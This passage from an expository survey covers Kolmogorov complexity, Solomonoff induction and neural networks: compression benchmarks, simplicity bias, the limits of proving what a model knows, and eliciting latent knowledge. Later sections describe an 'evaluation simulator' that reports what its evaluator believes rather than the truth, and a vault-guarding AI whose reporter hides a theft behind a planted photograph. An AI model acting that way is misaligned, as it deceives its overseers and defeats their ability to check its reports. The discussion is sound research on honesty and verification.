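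Transformers' good predictions did not carry over to sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times as long as those in training, on either the context trees or the 15 tasks. LSTMs did best on the context trees at this length. The ideal predictor should improve with more data from the same source. A defender can fairly reply that the training target was itself capped at 256 symbols, so the theory guaranteed nothing beyond that length. But then the Transformers' success depends on the cap, as critics of bounded versions would expect.

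### What a small average error leaves open

In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026), Li and Teng examine how much of the ideal predictor's guarantee still holds when a trained network comes close to the mixture but doesn't match it. They measure closeness by η, the network's extra log loss over a whole sequence, averaged over the training distribution.

Suppose a program with weight 2⁻³⁰ prints an endless sequence whose opening has about the same probability under the mixture. A perfect predictor can be changed to assign probability one half to each of the ten million bits after this opening. The change adds at most 2⁻³⁰ × 10⁷, or about 0.009 bits, to the average loss, because training sequences hardly ever start this way, but the predictor now does no better than chance on those ten million bits of the sequence.

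In general, the extra squared error on a source of weight w can be of order η/w, and Li and Teng prove that no better bound is possible for infinitely many sources. With the Solomonoff weights, the worst-case error therefore grows exponentially with a source's Kolmogorov complexity, while the exact ideal predictor's error grows only linearly. The theorem shows that a low average loss does not rule out predictors with errors this large, but it does not show that training produces them.

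The average result is much better. If test sources appear with the same probabilities as in training, the expected extra squared error is at most about 0.7η. This may help explain why networks score well on broad benchmarks but still fail badly on rare tasks.

By the same analysis, the choice of universal machine matters more for an approximate predictor than for the exact ideal. If translating between two machines takes at most 20 bits, switching machines adds only a modest, fixed amount of error for the exact ideal. For an approximate predictor, the bound also includes a term that multiplies η by up to 4²⁰, or about a trillion. Li and Teng suggest protecting important tasks by giving them a fixed share of the training data. With a share of 1 per cent, the corresponding term is of order 100η, however rare the tasks were before. This advice is useful, but someone has to decide which tasks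 are important, and the universal prior does not help with that decision.

### Language models as compressors

A good predictor is also a good compressor, because arithmetic coding can turn a model's predictions into a compressed file whose length in bits is almost exactly the model's log loss. Anyone with the same model can recover the original. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) used this method to compare language models with standard compressors on a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale image patches and recorded speech.

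The table gives compressed size as a percentage of original size. The standard compressors worked on the whole data set, and the language models on pieces of 2,048 bytes.

| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech | Text, counting the model's size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| LZMA2 | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 23.0 |
| PNG (for images) | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 42.9 |
| FLAC (for audio) | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 | 89.5 |
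| Transformer, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 8.9 | 53.4 | 23.1 | 1,408.9 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

Chinchilla, a model DeepMind introduced in 2022, compressed images better than PNG and speech better than FLAC, although it was trained almost entirely on text. The abstract gives even lower compression rates, 43.4 per cent for images and 16.4 per cent for speech. Delétang and colleagues attribute this to in-context learning, in which the model adapts to its input without changing its parameters. They consider it possible but unlikely that the training data included some images or recordings encoded as text.

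The last column includes the space needed to store the model. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, so the model and the compressed text together are 140 times as large as the original gigabyte of text. Chinchilla would have to compress nearly a terabyte of similar text before its savings over LZMA2 made up for its size. The small Transformer beats LZMA2 on text even with its size included, but it was trained on the first tenth of the same Wikipedia file. On images and speech, it more than doubles the size of the data.

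Whether to count the model's size depends on the claim. Kolmogorov complexity includes everything needed to print a file, so Chinchilla's 8.3 per cent, which leaves out the parameters, is not an estimate of the text's complexity. If the claim is only that Chinchilla predicts like the ideal, its parameters can count as background knowledge from earlier data. Chinchilla should then be compared with an ideal predictor that has read the same training text, but nobody can compute that predictor's loss.

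A third way of counting includes the training program instead of the parameters. The network starts untrained and learns from the file as it compresses it, so the early parts take more bits. Finzi and colleagues' simpler estimate of epiplexity uses the same kind of sum over training. Delétang and colleagues note that this way of counting gives large networks better compression rates, but decompressing the file requires repeating the training, which took too much computation for models of this size.

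Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, later looked for networks small enough to remain competitive compressors when their parameters count toward the compressed size. They trained small Transformers on 165 gigabytes of text, image or audio data and combinations of them. The small models could handle several kinds of data well if they had trained on them, but transfer to a new kind was generally weak, unlike in large models. Training a Transformer to predict well therefore doesn't guarantee that it will do well on unfamiliar data. That ability seems to need scale, more varied data or both. This fits the hopes of the ideal's defenders, but it is also what one would expect if broader training simply covers more of the useful patterns.

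### Simplicity in untrained networks

A network might also favour simple patterns before it has seen any data. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* using Boolean functions, which give a yes-or-no answer for every combination of yes-or-no inputs. With seven inputs, for example, such a function is a list of 128 answers, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions.

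If one sets a network's parameters at random, it computes some function. Repeating this many times gives a prior P(f), the probability that a random network computes the function f. Mingard and colleagues compared P(f) with

2^(−K̃(f)),

where K̃(f) is a computable measure based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which shortens a string by referring back to pieces that have already occurred. A list of 128 identical answers has a low K̃, and a list with no repeated pattern has a high one. As Sterkenburg summarises the result, the prior followed this formula, and different ways of choosing the random parameters made little difference.

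The bias toward simple functions matters because complex functions vastly outnumber simple ones. If about 2ᵏ functions have complexity k and each has prior probability 2⁻ᵏ, every level of complexity has about the same total probability. A uniform prior would give almost all the probability to the most complex functions. Mingard and colleagues combined the measured prior with an estimate of how well functions of each kind fit the data, and accurately predicted which functions networks reach after ordinary training. They conclude that networks generalise well because this bias suits structured data.

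They use K̃ as a substitute for Kolmogorov complexity and suggest that formal results about Solomonoff induction might help explain why networks succeed. Sterkenburg accepts that the finding is interesting but objects that agreement with a popular compressor is evidence only that the network has one particular bias, not that this bias can stand in for a universal prior. Researchers still have to find out which kinds of data the bias suits.

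One reply is that Mingard and colleagues report similar results with other measures of complexity, as Sterkenburg himself notes. These results make it less likely that the finding is an accident of the Lempel-Ziv method, and they suggest a bias that a broad family of compressors share. Mingard and colleagues also describe the likeness to Solomonoff induction as only qualitative.

The reply supports a general bias toward regularity but not a link to the universal prior. For a list of only 128 answers, Kolmogorov complexity depends so heavily on the choice of universal machine that there is no single universal prior for the network to match. Kolmogorov and Lempel-Ziv complexity also differ most on patterns that don't repeat. The forum post *my mis adventures with algorithmic machine learning 1* gives the example of a list of consecutive numbers. A very short program can print the list, but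 a statistical compressor finds few repeated pieces in it. A network that gave such lists a high prior probability would be closer to Kolmogorov complexity than to Lempel-Ziv. Mingard and colleagues also changed the prior by moving the network between an ordered and a chaotic regime, so only some designs and settings produce the bias.

### Claims about language models

Young and Witbrock (2024), in *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction*, hypothesize that Transformers approximate the ideal predictor better than any other existing method, and consider evidence on both sides. The hypothesis assumes that one can rank methods by their distance from the ideal, which, by Sterkenburg's objection, requires first fixing a universal machine. Even with a fixed machine, LSTMs did better than Transformers in the experiments with longer sequences, which counts against the hypothesis.

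*Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) makes the claim in its title and cites the semi-computability of M(x). The claim also requires the assumption that training a language model corresponds to running more and more programs to approximate M(x).

*Understanding is Compression* (2024) argues that large models can bypass the incomputable prior because a fully trained model converges to the best Bayesian predictions. But these predictions are best for the distribution that produced the training data. Unless that distribution is universal, the result is an ordinary mixture with a restricted guarantee. The argument also depends on full training, which Li and Teng do not assume. Without full training, errors on rare sources can be very large.

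Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) give the defenders' most recent general account in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*. They argue that predicting the next token across diverse tasks teaches a model to compress whatever is in its input, and so to carry out Bayesian inference about the current task. They require the training data to be "sufficiently rich". Internet text covers many tasks, but nobody has shown that it gives useful weight to every computable pattern, and it is hard to say what that would mean for a finite collection of text.

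Other recent papers make weaker claims or disagree. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) acknowledges that Transformers and Solomonoff induction have no general mathematical equivalence, and that the ideal's convergence theorem does not automatically apply to Transformers. It takes from the ideal only the general principle of combining explanations according to the evidence. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) rejects the comparison. Exploiting statistical regularities, which Claude Shannon's information theory describes, is different from finding a program that generates the data. For example, a language model may continue the digits of π because they were in its training text, so doing this would not show that it had found a program for them.

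### How far the evidence goes

The time limit is a problem for every version of the claim. A Transformer applies a fixed number of layers for each symbol, while a short program may need billions of steps to print its next symbol. Grau-Moya and colleagues note that a network that simply imitated programs running for s steps would need about s layers. Some computations have shortcuts that need far fewer layers, and a model can do more steps by writing out its intermediate reasoning. But a network with any fixed amount of computation can at best approximate a mixture with a limit on running time. Time-limited versions of Kolmogorov complexity are also central to the mathematical work surveyed in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026), which covers settings where researchers have made the link between learning and compression precise.

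The ideal predictor has nevertheless influenced practice. Grau-Moya and colleagues took from it the idea of using random programs as training data. *Efficient compression of neural networks and datasets* (Barth and von Petersenn, 2025) cites the ideal as a reason to expect smaller models to generalise better on data from simple sources. The paper also cites the minimum description length principle, which favours short descriptions in a chosen code and can justify removing parameters without relying on an incomputable prior.

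The theory of the ideal predictor does not determine how to sample random programs for training, which is the most important practical decision in using them. Grau-Moya and colleagues made interesting programs 137 times more common by changing how they sampled, and they proved that this kind of change preserves universality. Both distributions therefore satisfy the theory, but a network with limited training may learn much more from one than from the other. Grau-Moya and colleagues also concede that human text is better suited to human tasks than the output of random programs.

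Trained networks can carry out Bayesian averaging over restricted classes, and large ones adapt to surprisingly unfamiliar data. Neither result requires a universal prior, so the experiments support a narrower conclusion than defenders hope for. A stronger test would fix an ordinary programming language in advance and vary program length and running time separately. If networks kept improving at the same rate on short, slow programs as on short, quick ones, that would be evidence that they approximate the ideal predictor rather than its time-limited versions. One could also train identical networks on either random programs or the same amount of simpler artificial data, then compare them on tasks that weren't used to design either dataset.

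## What can be proved about what a machine knows

A company may have to prove to others what its model knows. Suppose it discovers that it trained a model on a hospital's patient records. It alters the model to remove them and tells the hospital they are gone, but the hospital suspects they are still there. Under definitions based on Kolmogorov complexity, it is much easier to prove that the records are still there than that they are gone.

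Let x be the model's parameters and y the records, a file of ten million bits. The conditional complexity K(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that prints y from x. If the hospital's engineers write a 50,000-bit program that does this, anyone can run it and compare the output with the file. The engineers don't have to show that their program is the shortest or explain how the model stores the records. The company has to show that every program of up to, say, a million bits fails. Testing them one by one can't show this, because some programs will still be running whenever the company stops.

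The hospital's evidence has one gap, because if the file were dummy data from a short program, the engineers' program might regenerate it without using the parameters. Real patient records almost certainly have no description as short as 50,000 bits, but the hospital may not be able to prove this.

### Chaitin's theorem

The company might instead look for a mathematical proof, since a single proof can show that none of infinitely many programs ever prints the records. A theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974 rules out such a proof in most cases. It applies to any formal theory that proves only true statements and whose proofs a program can list. For each such theory, there is a number c such that the theory never proves that a particular string has Kolmogorov complexity above c.

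The proof resembles the one that Kolmogorov complexity is incomputable, but the program searches through proofs instead of computing complexities. Suppose a program goes through all the theory's proofs until it finds one showing that some string has complexity above 1,000,000, and then prints that string. Suppose also that the whole program, including the axioms, the proof checker and the search instructions, is 20,000 bits long. If it found such a proof, it would print a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can print. This is a contradiction, so the theory contains no such proof.

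The argument also covers conditional complexity. The search program can take the model's parameters x as input and look for a proof that K(y | x) is above 1,000,000 for some file y. If it found one, it would be a short program that prints y from x, which would contradict the proof. The company therefore cannot get its proof from this theory, even if the records are gone.

Most of the unprovable statements are true. Only about one in 2⁹⁹⁹⁹⁹⁹ strings of two million bits has a program of a million bits or fewer, yet the theory cannot prove that any particular string lacks one. Adding "this string has complexity above 1,000,000" as an axiom would make the theory two million bits longer, because the axiom would contain the whole string.

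Programs that don't rely on formal proof also fail. *The normalized algorithmic information distance can not be approximated* (Bauwens and Blinnikov, 2020) gives a short proof that no program can produce reliable lower bounds on Kolmogorov complexity that grow without limit, even if it can raise its bounds as it runs. A better compressor or a longer search doesn't help, because it can only lower the upper bound.

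### Mutual information

Algorithmic mutual information, K(y) − K(y | x), measures how much the parameters x shorten the description of the records y. To show that the model has at least a million bits of information about the records, the hospital needs a lower bound on K(y). To show that it has at most a million, the company needs a lower bound on K(y | x), unless the parameters or the records are too short for the information to exceed a million bits. Chaitin's theorem rules out proofs of large lower bounds on either quantity.

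No method can produce reliable and ever larger lower bounds on the difference, even by bounding it directly instead of bounding either complexity. A string's mutual information with itself equals its own complexity up to a constant, so a method that produced such bounds for mutual information would also produce them for complexity.

A program also cannot produce upper bounds on mutual information that fall to the true value. The proof uses the one-time pad, an encryption method that flips the bits of a message wherever a random string, the mask, has a 1. With a random mask, the encrypted text has almost no information about nearly any message. Suppose a program could produce such bounds. A second program could then search all million-bit masks for one where the bounds confirm that more than half of all messages share fewer than 500,000 bits with their encrypted versions. Such masks exist,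 so the search ends. But the mask it finds can be described briefly by the search program and the number one million. Anyone with the encrypted text can use this description to recover the message, so the text and the message share almost all of the message's information. For most messages this is nearly a million bits, which contradicts the bounds.

Researchers often compare files by a related quantity, the normalised information distance, which is

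max{K(x | y), K(y | x)} / max{K(x), K(y)}.

The normalized information distance between two files is close to 0 if each file makes the other easy to describe and close to 1 if they have nothing in common. In practice, people estimate it with compressors such as gzip. On a suitable universal machine, always answering 1/2 gives an error of at most 1/2. Bauwens and Blinnikov prove that no method that approaches its answer from one side only can guarantee a smaller error. Any method that converges to the exact value must, for some pairs of strings of up to n bits, reverse direction a number of times at least proportional to n/log n.

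### Arguments from size and origin

Chaitin's theorem limits what one can prove from a string alone, but people often know where a string came from. Someone who records two million coin tosses can be practically certain that the result has complexity above a million, although they can't prove it. Similarly, a company can sometimes argue from how its model was made that the model lacks some information.

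Such arguments rest on a conservation law, which Levin (2013) discusses in *Forbidden Information*. Under a slightly refined definition of mutual information, no computation, random process or combination of the two can increase the information one string has about another by more than a small constant, except by luck. The chance of gaining k bits by luck is about 2⁻ᵏ. Suppose the hospital creates a 128-bit password by tossing a coin after the model's training has ended. If the model has had no contact with the password, the chance that it has at least 40 bits of information about the password is about one in a trillion.

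The company could therefore train a new model from scratch without the patient records. The new model could contain only the information about those records that is in the remaining data, so the hospital could examine the data instead of the parameters. This is an improvement because people can read documents and check where they came from. But an insurer's files in the same data set might contain many of the same diagnoses, and Chaitin's theorem applies to data sets as well as to models.

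Removing documents also doesn't remove what the remaining documents imply. If the instructions for making a toxin follow from ordinary chemistry textbooks, a model trained on those textbooks may have information about the instructions even if its developers deleted every text that mentions the toxin. Under mutual information, the instructions count as present no matter how hard they are to work out.

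The size of the model gives a simpler limit, since a model that fits into a million bits can't have much more than a million bits of information about anything. This could reassure a hospital about a small program in a medical device. It doesn't help with a model of 70 billion parameters at two bytes each, because a ten-million-bit file would fill less than a thousandth of one per cent of the space.

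If the definition of knowledge includes a resource limit, the absence of knowledge is decidable in principle, because one can run every permitted program until its time runs out. For L-knowledge with L = 540 and a fixed set of recorded situations, the number of programs is finite, but it exceeds 10¹⁶⁰, so the company couldn't finish the check.

### Rice's theorem and finite networks

The hospital might care less about what the model stores than about whether any prompt will make it print a patient's record. Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no program can answer questions of this kind for all programs. His theorem covers every property that depends only on a program's inputs and outputs, provided some programs have it and others lack it.

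No program can decide, for every program, whether it ever prints a patient's record. Suppose a checker could. To find out whether a program p halts on input w, someone could write a new program that ignores its prompt, runs p on w without printing anything, and then prints a record. The new program prints a record exactly when p halts on w, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

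*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) notes that Rice's theorem does not cover properties of a machine's description, such as whether it has at most 100 states. The theorem applies to Alexander's definition of knowledge, on which a machine knows what it would list on command, because that definition depends only on outputs. It does not apply directly to L-knowledge, which depends on the execution trace, because two programs with the same outputs can have different traces.

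Rice's theorem shows that no checker can decide a nontrivial property of behavior for all programs, including those that run forever. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) uses the halting problem to prove a similar result for a checker that receives any model and a second program that judges the model's outputs. But an ordinary feed-forward network applies a fixed number of layers and then stops, so the question is decidable for such networks.

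A fixed language model that accepts up to 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁴⁶⁹⁹, possible inputs. If the model chooses its output without randomness and the output has a maximum length, a program can try every input and check each output for patient records. The hospital's question is therefore computable for this model, but it is intractable. A computer that had tested 10¹⁸ inputs a second since the beginning of the universe would have tested only about 4 × 10³⁵.

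Cleverer methods can sometimes avoid trying every input, but not always. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) surveys the known limits, including a proof that checking even simple properties of a common type of network is NP-complete. This is the same class of hard problems that Subset Sum belongs to. Großmann stresses that these are worst-case results. Engineers may be able to check a particular network quickly, especially if they designed it to be easy to check.

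Without a limit on input length, the problem is much harder but can still be decidable. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies a simplified Transformer in which each position attends to only one other position. It proves that a program can decide whether such a network accepts any input at all, but that in the worst case the program needs memory exponential in the network's size. One reason is that a Transformer whose size grows only as a power of N can count up to 2 to the power 2ᴺ, which is about 10³⁰⁸ for N = 10. A small network could therefore accept only inputs far longer than anyone could test.

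A network run repeatedly on its own output can compute anything a program can. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) constructs a network only four units wide that simulates a Turing machine when run this way. But the construction stores the machine's state in the digits of the network's numbers, so a long computation needs more digits than real hardware provides. With a fixed number of digits, the network has finitely many states and must eventually stop or repeat itself. An agent that can write to an ever-growing set of files is closer to the case Rice's theorem describes.

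*On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification* (Agarwal, 2026) describes the choice as a trade-off among three properties. A sound check never approves a misaligned system, a general one covers all inputs, and a tractable one runs in polynomial time. No procedure can have all three, although any two are possible. Trying all 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ prompts would be sound and general but not tractable. Testing the model on a million prompts and approving it for all others is general and tractable but not sound, because the model may fail on the next prompt. The company could approve the model only for the prompts it has tested, which is sound and tractable but not general.

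### Hasan's incompleteness result

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, applies Chaitin's argument to checking individual outputs. Hasan encodes each case as a string x that contains an input z, the system's output y and a safety policy Π. P(x) is the statement that y satisfies Π on z. A verifier is a formal theory like those in Chaitin's theorem, and it certifies a case if it can prove P(x).

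The result assumes that safe cases are plentiful. For infinitely many lengths m, at least a fixed fraction of all m-bit strings must encode cases that comply with the policy. Since few strings have short programs, some safe cases must then have very high Kolmogorov complexity. Hasan proves that for all sufficiently large n, the verifier cannot prove any statement of the form

P(x) and K(x) > n.

He concludes from this that no fixed verifier can certify all safe cases above any given level of complexity, and that this limits safety verification even with unlimited computing power.

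The theorem is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. The verifier can't prove the combined statement because it can't prove K(x) > n, but it may still be able to prove P(x) easily. Suppose a policy limits a car to 50 kilometres per hour. An input might contain a million bits of random noise from the car's camera, which makes the input's complexity very high. If the output is "drive at 40", a verifier can prove compliance by comparing two numbers. The same is true of any policy that a program can check case by case, such as keeping a minimum stopping distance at a given speed.

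For some policies, no fixed verifier can certify every safe case. If the system writes software and the policy is that the software must never crash, this follows from the halting problem. This happens because the policy is hard to decide, not because the cases are complex, so a verifier may fail to certify even a very short safe program.

The assumption that safe cases are plentiful is plausible if most of the input is noise and the encoding wastes little space. It can fail if the encoding has such strict formatting that almost no string represents a valid case. But the theorem doesn't depend on this assumption, which is used only to show that complex safe cases exist.

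Hasan recommends that systems attach a proof of safety to each output, so that the verifier only has to check the proof. This is sensible for the car. The recommendation works because safety is often provable for individual cases, however complex. If a theory could not prove that some output was safe, a system could not attach a valid proof in that theory to it.

The complexity argument is stronger when the policy is about missing information. If the company requires that no program of up to a million bits be able to recover the records from the model, then proving compliance means proving a lower bound on K(y | x), which Chaitin's theorem rules out.

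### Honesty in a causal model

Even a complete test of a model's answers requires someone to know the correct ones. This is the main difficulty in eliciting latent knowledge, where people want answers about things they cannot observe. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the problem and proves that no training strategy of a certain kind is guaranteed to solve it.

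They describe the situation with a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show which variables affect which others. In their main example, a system receives weather reports with measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and answers questions about the weather. Arrows run from sunshine to the measurements, from the measurements and the question to the system's answer, and from the answer to the reward. There is no arrow from sunshine to the reward because sunshine is latent for the developers, meaning that they don't observe it and so cannot grade the answers against it.

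The diagram also defines what can change after training. A distribution shift replaces the probabilities of one or more variables and leaves the rest of the diagram unchanged. For example, temperatures might average 10°C during training and 20°C in the country where the developers later use the system.

An agent in this theory is a map that assigns a policy to every distribution shift, and a policy determines the answer to each combination of question and measurements. The agent is robustly capable if its policy gets the highest possible expected reward under every shift. Suppose the wind gauge jams and always reports no wind, while the developers grade the answers using another weather station. A robustly capable agent stops repeating the gauge's reading and estimates the wind from its other measurements.

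To define honesty, Friedl and colleagues distinguish the true diagram from the agent's own model of the world. An answer is truthful if it matches the true value of the variable. It is honest if it is the most probable value according to the agent's model, given what the agent observes:

Pr_A(Y = y | observations) ≥ Pr_A(Y = y′ | observations) for every possible value y′.

Here Pr_A is probability in the agent's model, Y is the variable in question and y is the agent's answer. A football referee relying on linesmen who are right 99 per cent of the time will occasionally make an honest but false call.

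For capable agents with enough information, honest answers are the same as true ones. Richens and Everitt proved earlier that, under certain conditions, an agent that performs almost optimally under every shift must have learned a nearly correct causal model. If its observations also determine the answer, its best guess is the truth. Rewarding true answers then rewards honest ones, provided the evaluator can tell which answers are true.

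### What feedback cannot distinguish

The evaluator usually has to estimate the truth too. Suppose that in the training region, days are sunny exactly when the temperature is above 20°C, and the evaluator grades answers about sunshine by this rule, so every grade is correct. An honest agent reports its own best guess about the sunshine, while an evaluation simulator reports what it expects the evaluator to believe. Both answer every training question correctly and receive full reward, however many questions there are.

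The developers then use the system in the tropics, where it can be 30°C with heavy rain and no sun. The honest agent accounts for the rain and answers that the sun is not shining. The simulator answers that the sun is shining, because the evaluator's rule would give that answer. If the simulator has an accurate model of the weather, its answer is false according to that model.

The impossibility theorem generalises this example. It assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes under the training distributions but makes some under another distribution. It also assumes that the training strategy is indifferent between robustly capable agents, meaning that, for all the developers know, it might produce any agent that performs optimally in training. Under these assumptions, the strategy may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

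The proof compares the goal of giving the answer most likely to be true with the goal of giving the answer the evaluator believes. Both goals have the same optimal policies under the training distributions, so an agent that gives the answer the evaluator believes under every distribution is also optimal for telling the truth during training. An indifferent strategy may produce this agent, which gives false answers under the distribution where the evaluator makes mistakes.

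The result is worse if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict. Suppose one training day in twenty is hot and overcast, and the evaluator marks "sunny" as correct on those days. An honest agent loses 5 per cent of the available reward, so every robustly capable agent is a simulator. Random mistakes, such as slips of the hand, need not have this effect, because the agent cannot gain by predicting them.

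None of this depends on incomputability. If the weather example allows only high or low temperature and rain or no rain, an agent's policy for sunshine questions in a given climate is a table of four answers that a person can write out by hand. A time limit or a restricted family of predictors would make the definition of knowledge computable, but the honest agent and the simulator would still receive the same feedback. Similarly, no amount of data on planetary positions can favour one astronomical program over another that predicts the same positions.

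The theorem is also modest, since it concludes only that a strategy may produce a simulator and gives no probability that it will. This conclusion follows largely from the assumption of indifference, because a strategy that might produce any successful agent might obviously produce a bad one. The result is useful because it shows which assumptions a solution has to violate.

### Strategies that escape the assumptions

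Developers can give the evaluator more information. If they install sunshine sensors at some tropical stations, they can include hot, rainy days in the training data, and the simulator no longer behaves like the honest agent on those days. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, which astronomers had inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle observed it through a telescope in 1846. But the theorem applies again if the evaluator still makes mistakes under some other distribution, and some facts may never become observable. Developers can also avoid the problem by using the system only under conditions that the training covered, but then they can't use it for the questions that people most want answered.

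A training method can also favour some successful agents over others. Real training probably does, since Mingard and colleagues found that networks are biased towards simple functions. This bias could help if the honest agent is simpler or faster than the simulator, which has to model the evaluator and may need extra computation to do so. But an evaluator's crude rule can be much simpler than the weather, and then the same bias favours the simulator. Developers would need evidence about which case they are in.

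The developers could also give feedback on the agent's internal computation, not only on its answers, as Friedl and colleagues suggest for future work. The honest agent and the simulator may compute the same answer in different ways, and a method that detected the difference could reward only the honest agent. But the developers would first need a reliable way to read the agent's beliefs from its internal state.

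Friedl and colleagues state that their results apply not only to agents but also to systems without goals, like Scientist AI, because such systems can still learn to predict an evaluator's judgements.

The theory makes several assumptions in the developers' favour. It assumes that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables, so that every question has a clear meaning for both. A real network might have no variable for "sunshine", and it would then be unclear what an honest answer is. The theory also considers only single best guesses, not probabilities, and only questions about the values of variables, not about causes. Without shared variables, honest answers would probably be harder to guarantee.

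## Tests used in place of an incomputable definition

The Alignment Research Center did not formally define knowledge when it posed the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, and most experiments since then have not used a formal definition either.

### The diamond vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A predictor receives the video so far from a camera in the vault, along with a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI carries out the actions whose predicted video people would rate highest. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond and leave a photograph of it in front of the camera. The predicted video would look perfect, so the AI might choose this plan.

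To predict that video, the predictor has to infer that the photograph will be there, so it seems to know that the diamond will be gone. A reporter that translated the predictor's internal state directly would reveal the theft. A reporter that instead simulated a person watching the video, like the evaluation simulator in the impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues, would answer that the diamond is safe.

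The predictor meets the Center's informal criterion for knowing about the photograph if it behaves differently because of the photograph in order to lower its loss. Suppose again that one number inside the predictor is high when a photograph has replaced the diamond. If the number were low on the night of the theft, the predictor would forecast an empty pedestal, but the camera would show a diamond, so the loss would be high. The predictor therefore meets the criterion.

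Christiano and colleagues add that the question must be about something definite in the world, that the right and wrong answers must be very different, and that the AI must understand how people use the words. They treat a case that meets all their conditions as strong evidence of knowledge, but they don't claim that all knowledge meets these conditions.

The criterion gives sensible answers in several cases that caused trouble for formal definitions. It excludes the imprint of an object on a computer's casing, which affects nothing the computer does, and an encrypted text that a predictor stores without the key. It also doesn't require choosing a limit on program length or running time. But it would be too narrow as a full definition. A network that has learned the capital of Mongolia doesn't use this fact while predicting the weather, but most people would say the network still knows it.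 The criterion is also hard to apply to a network with billions of parameters, because it requires finding out why the network gets a low loss.

### Why the term stayed informal

The Center's research works like a game between a "builder", who proposes a way to train the reporter, and a "breaker", who describes a possible predictor for which the method would produce a reporter that hides something the predictor knows. One clear failure is enough to reject the method. Christiano and colleagues argue that every method so far fails in cases where the predictor obviously knows the answer, so a definition of knowledge would not change which methods are rejected. A method whose only failures were debatable would already be a major advance.

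Debatable cases are easy to find. Suppose the AI explains flu by viruses and its overseers explain it by miasma, a kind of bad air. If the overseers ask whether there was miasma at a party where ten guests fell ill, the honest answer is unclear. Christiano and colleagues lean towards "yes", because something real at the party caused the pattern that the overseers call miasma, but they would not treat such a case as a convincing failure.

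Demski objected that some questions can't be answered without a definition of knowledge. The Center wanted a method that works even if the correct translation takes an arbitrarily large amount of computation. If such translations can occur, no practical method will produce them, and showing that they can't occur requires such a definition. He also thought that a good definition might lead directly to a solution.

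Christiano agreed that the criterion is not well defined and that a definition might help. But he thought researchers could focus on clear failures for now, and that by the time only borderline cases were left, their progress would probably have removed most of the ambiguity. He also suggested that if knowledge is what the predictor uses to lower its loss, the translation may not need to be much more complex than the predictor and the human view of the world together. He conceded that impossibility arguments are different, because they often depend on cases where it isn't clear whether the model knows the answer.

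This is a good reply for someone who wants to reject bad methods, but it doesn't help someone who has to show that a model lacks some knowledge, like the company that removed a hospital's records. A claim that knowledge is missing covers borderline cases as well as clear ones, so the hospital could always ask what the company means by "gone".

### Linear probes

A researcher with a trained network needs something to measure. The simplest tool is a linear probe, which tries to read a fact from the network's activations, the numbers it computes at one layer while processing an input. If these numbers are a₁, a₂ and so on, the probe calculates

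s = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

and answers "yes" if s is positive. Training on labelled examples sets the weights w and the constant b. High accuracy on new examples shows that the activations contain usable information about the fact for linear predictors.

A probe's accuracy on its training examples shows very little. A probe on a layer with 5,000 activations has 5,000 weights, so it can almost always fit 1,000 labels perfectly, even if the labels were chosen by coin toss.

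A probe can also learn a fact from its training labels instead of finding it in the network. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a network knows which cities are in the northern hemisphere. If the activations contain each city's latitude as a number, the probe can learn from the labels that positive latitudes mean north, and then classify new cities correctly. A larger probe could learn more complicated rules this way, which is one reason to use linear probes. As a check, researchers can train the same kind of probe on the raw input or on an untrained network. If it does just as well there, its success on the trained network is no evidence that the network learned the fact.

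Researchers can test whether the network uses the fact by changing the activations along the probe's direction and checking whether the output changes. This test is closer to the Center's criterion, which requires behaviour to depend on the fact.

### Counting bits instead of errors

Two probes can be equally accurate although one of them had to learn much more from its labels. In 2020, Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed scoring probes by description length, which makes the difference visible. Imagine a sender who has 1,000 yes-or-no labels and a receiver who has only the network's activations for the same examples. The score is the number of bits needed to transmit the labels:

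1. The sender transmits the first 100 labels directly, at one bit each.
2. The sender and the receiver train identical probes on the labels sent so far.
3. The sender uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block of labels. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until no labels are left.

Suppose the probe gives the correct label a probability of 80 per cent in the second hundred and 95 per cent in the remaining 800. The total is 100 + 32 + 59, or 191 bits. On another network, the probe might stay at 60 per cent until it has seen 500 labels and only then reach 95 per cent. The total is 100 + 295 + 37, or 432 bits, although both probes end up equally accurate. Labels chosen by coin tosses would take about 1,000 bits or more. In another version of the method, the sender also transmits the probe, so a more complicated probe adds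 more bits.

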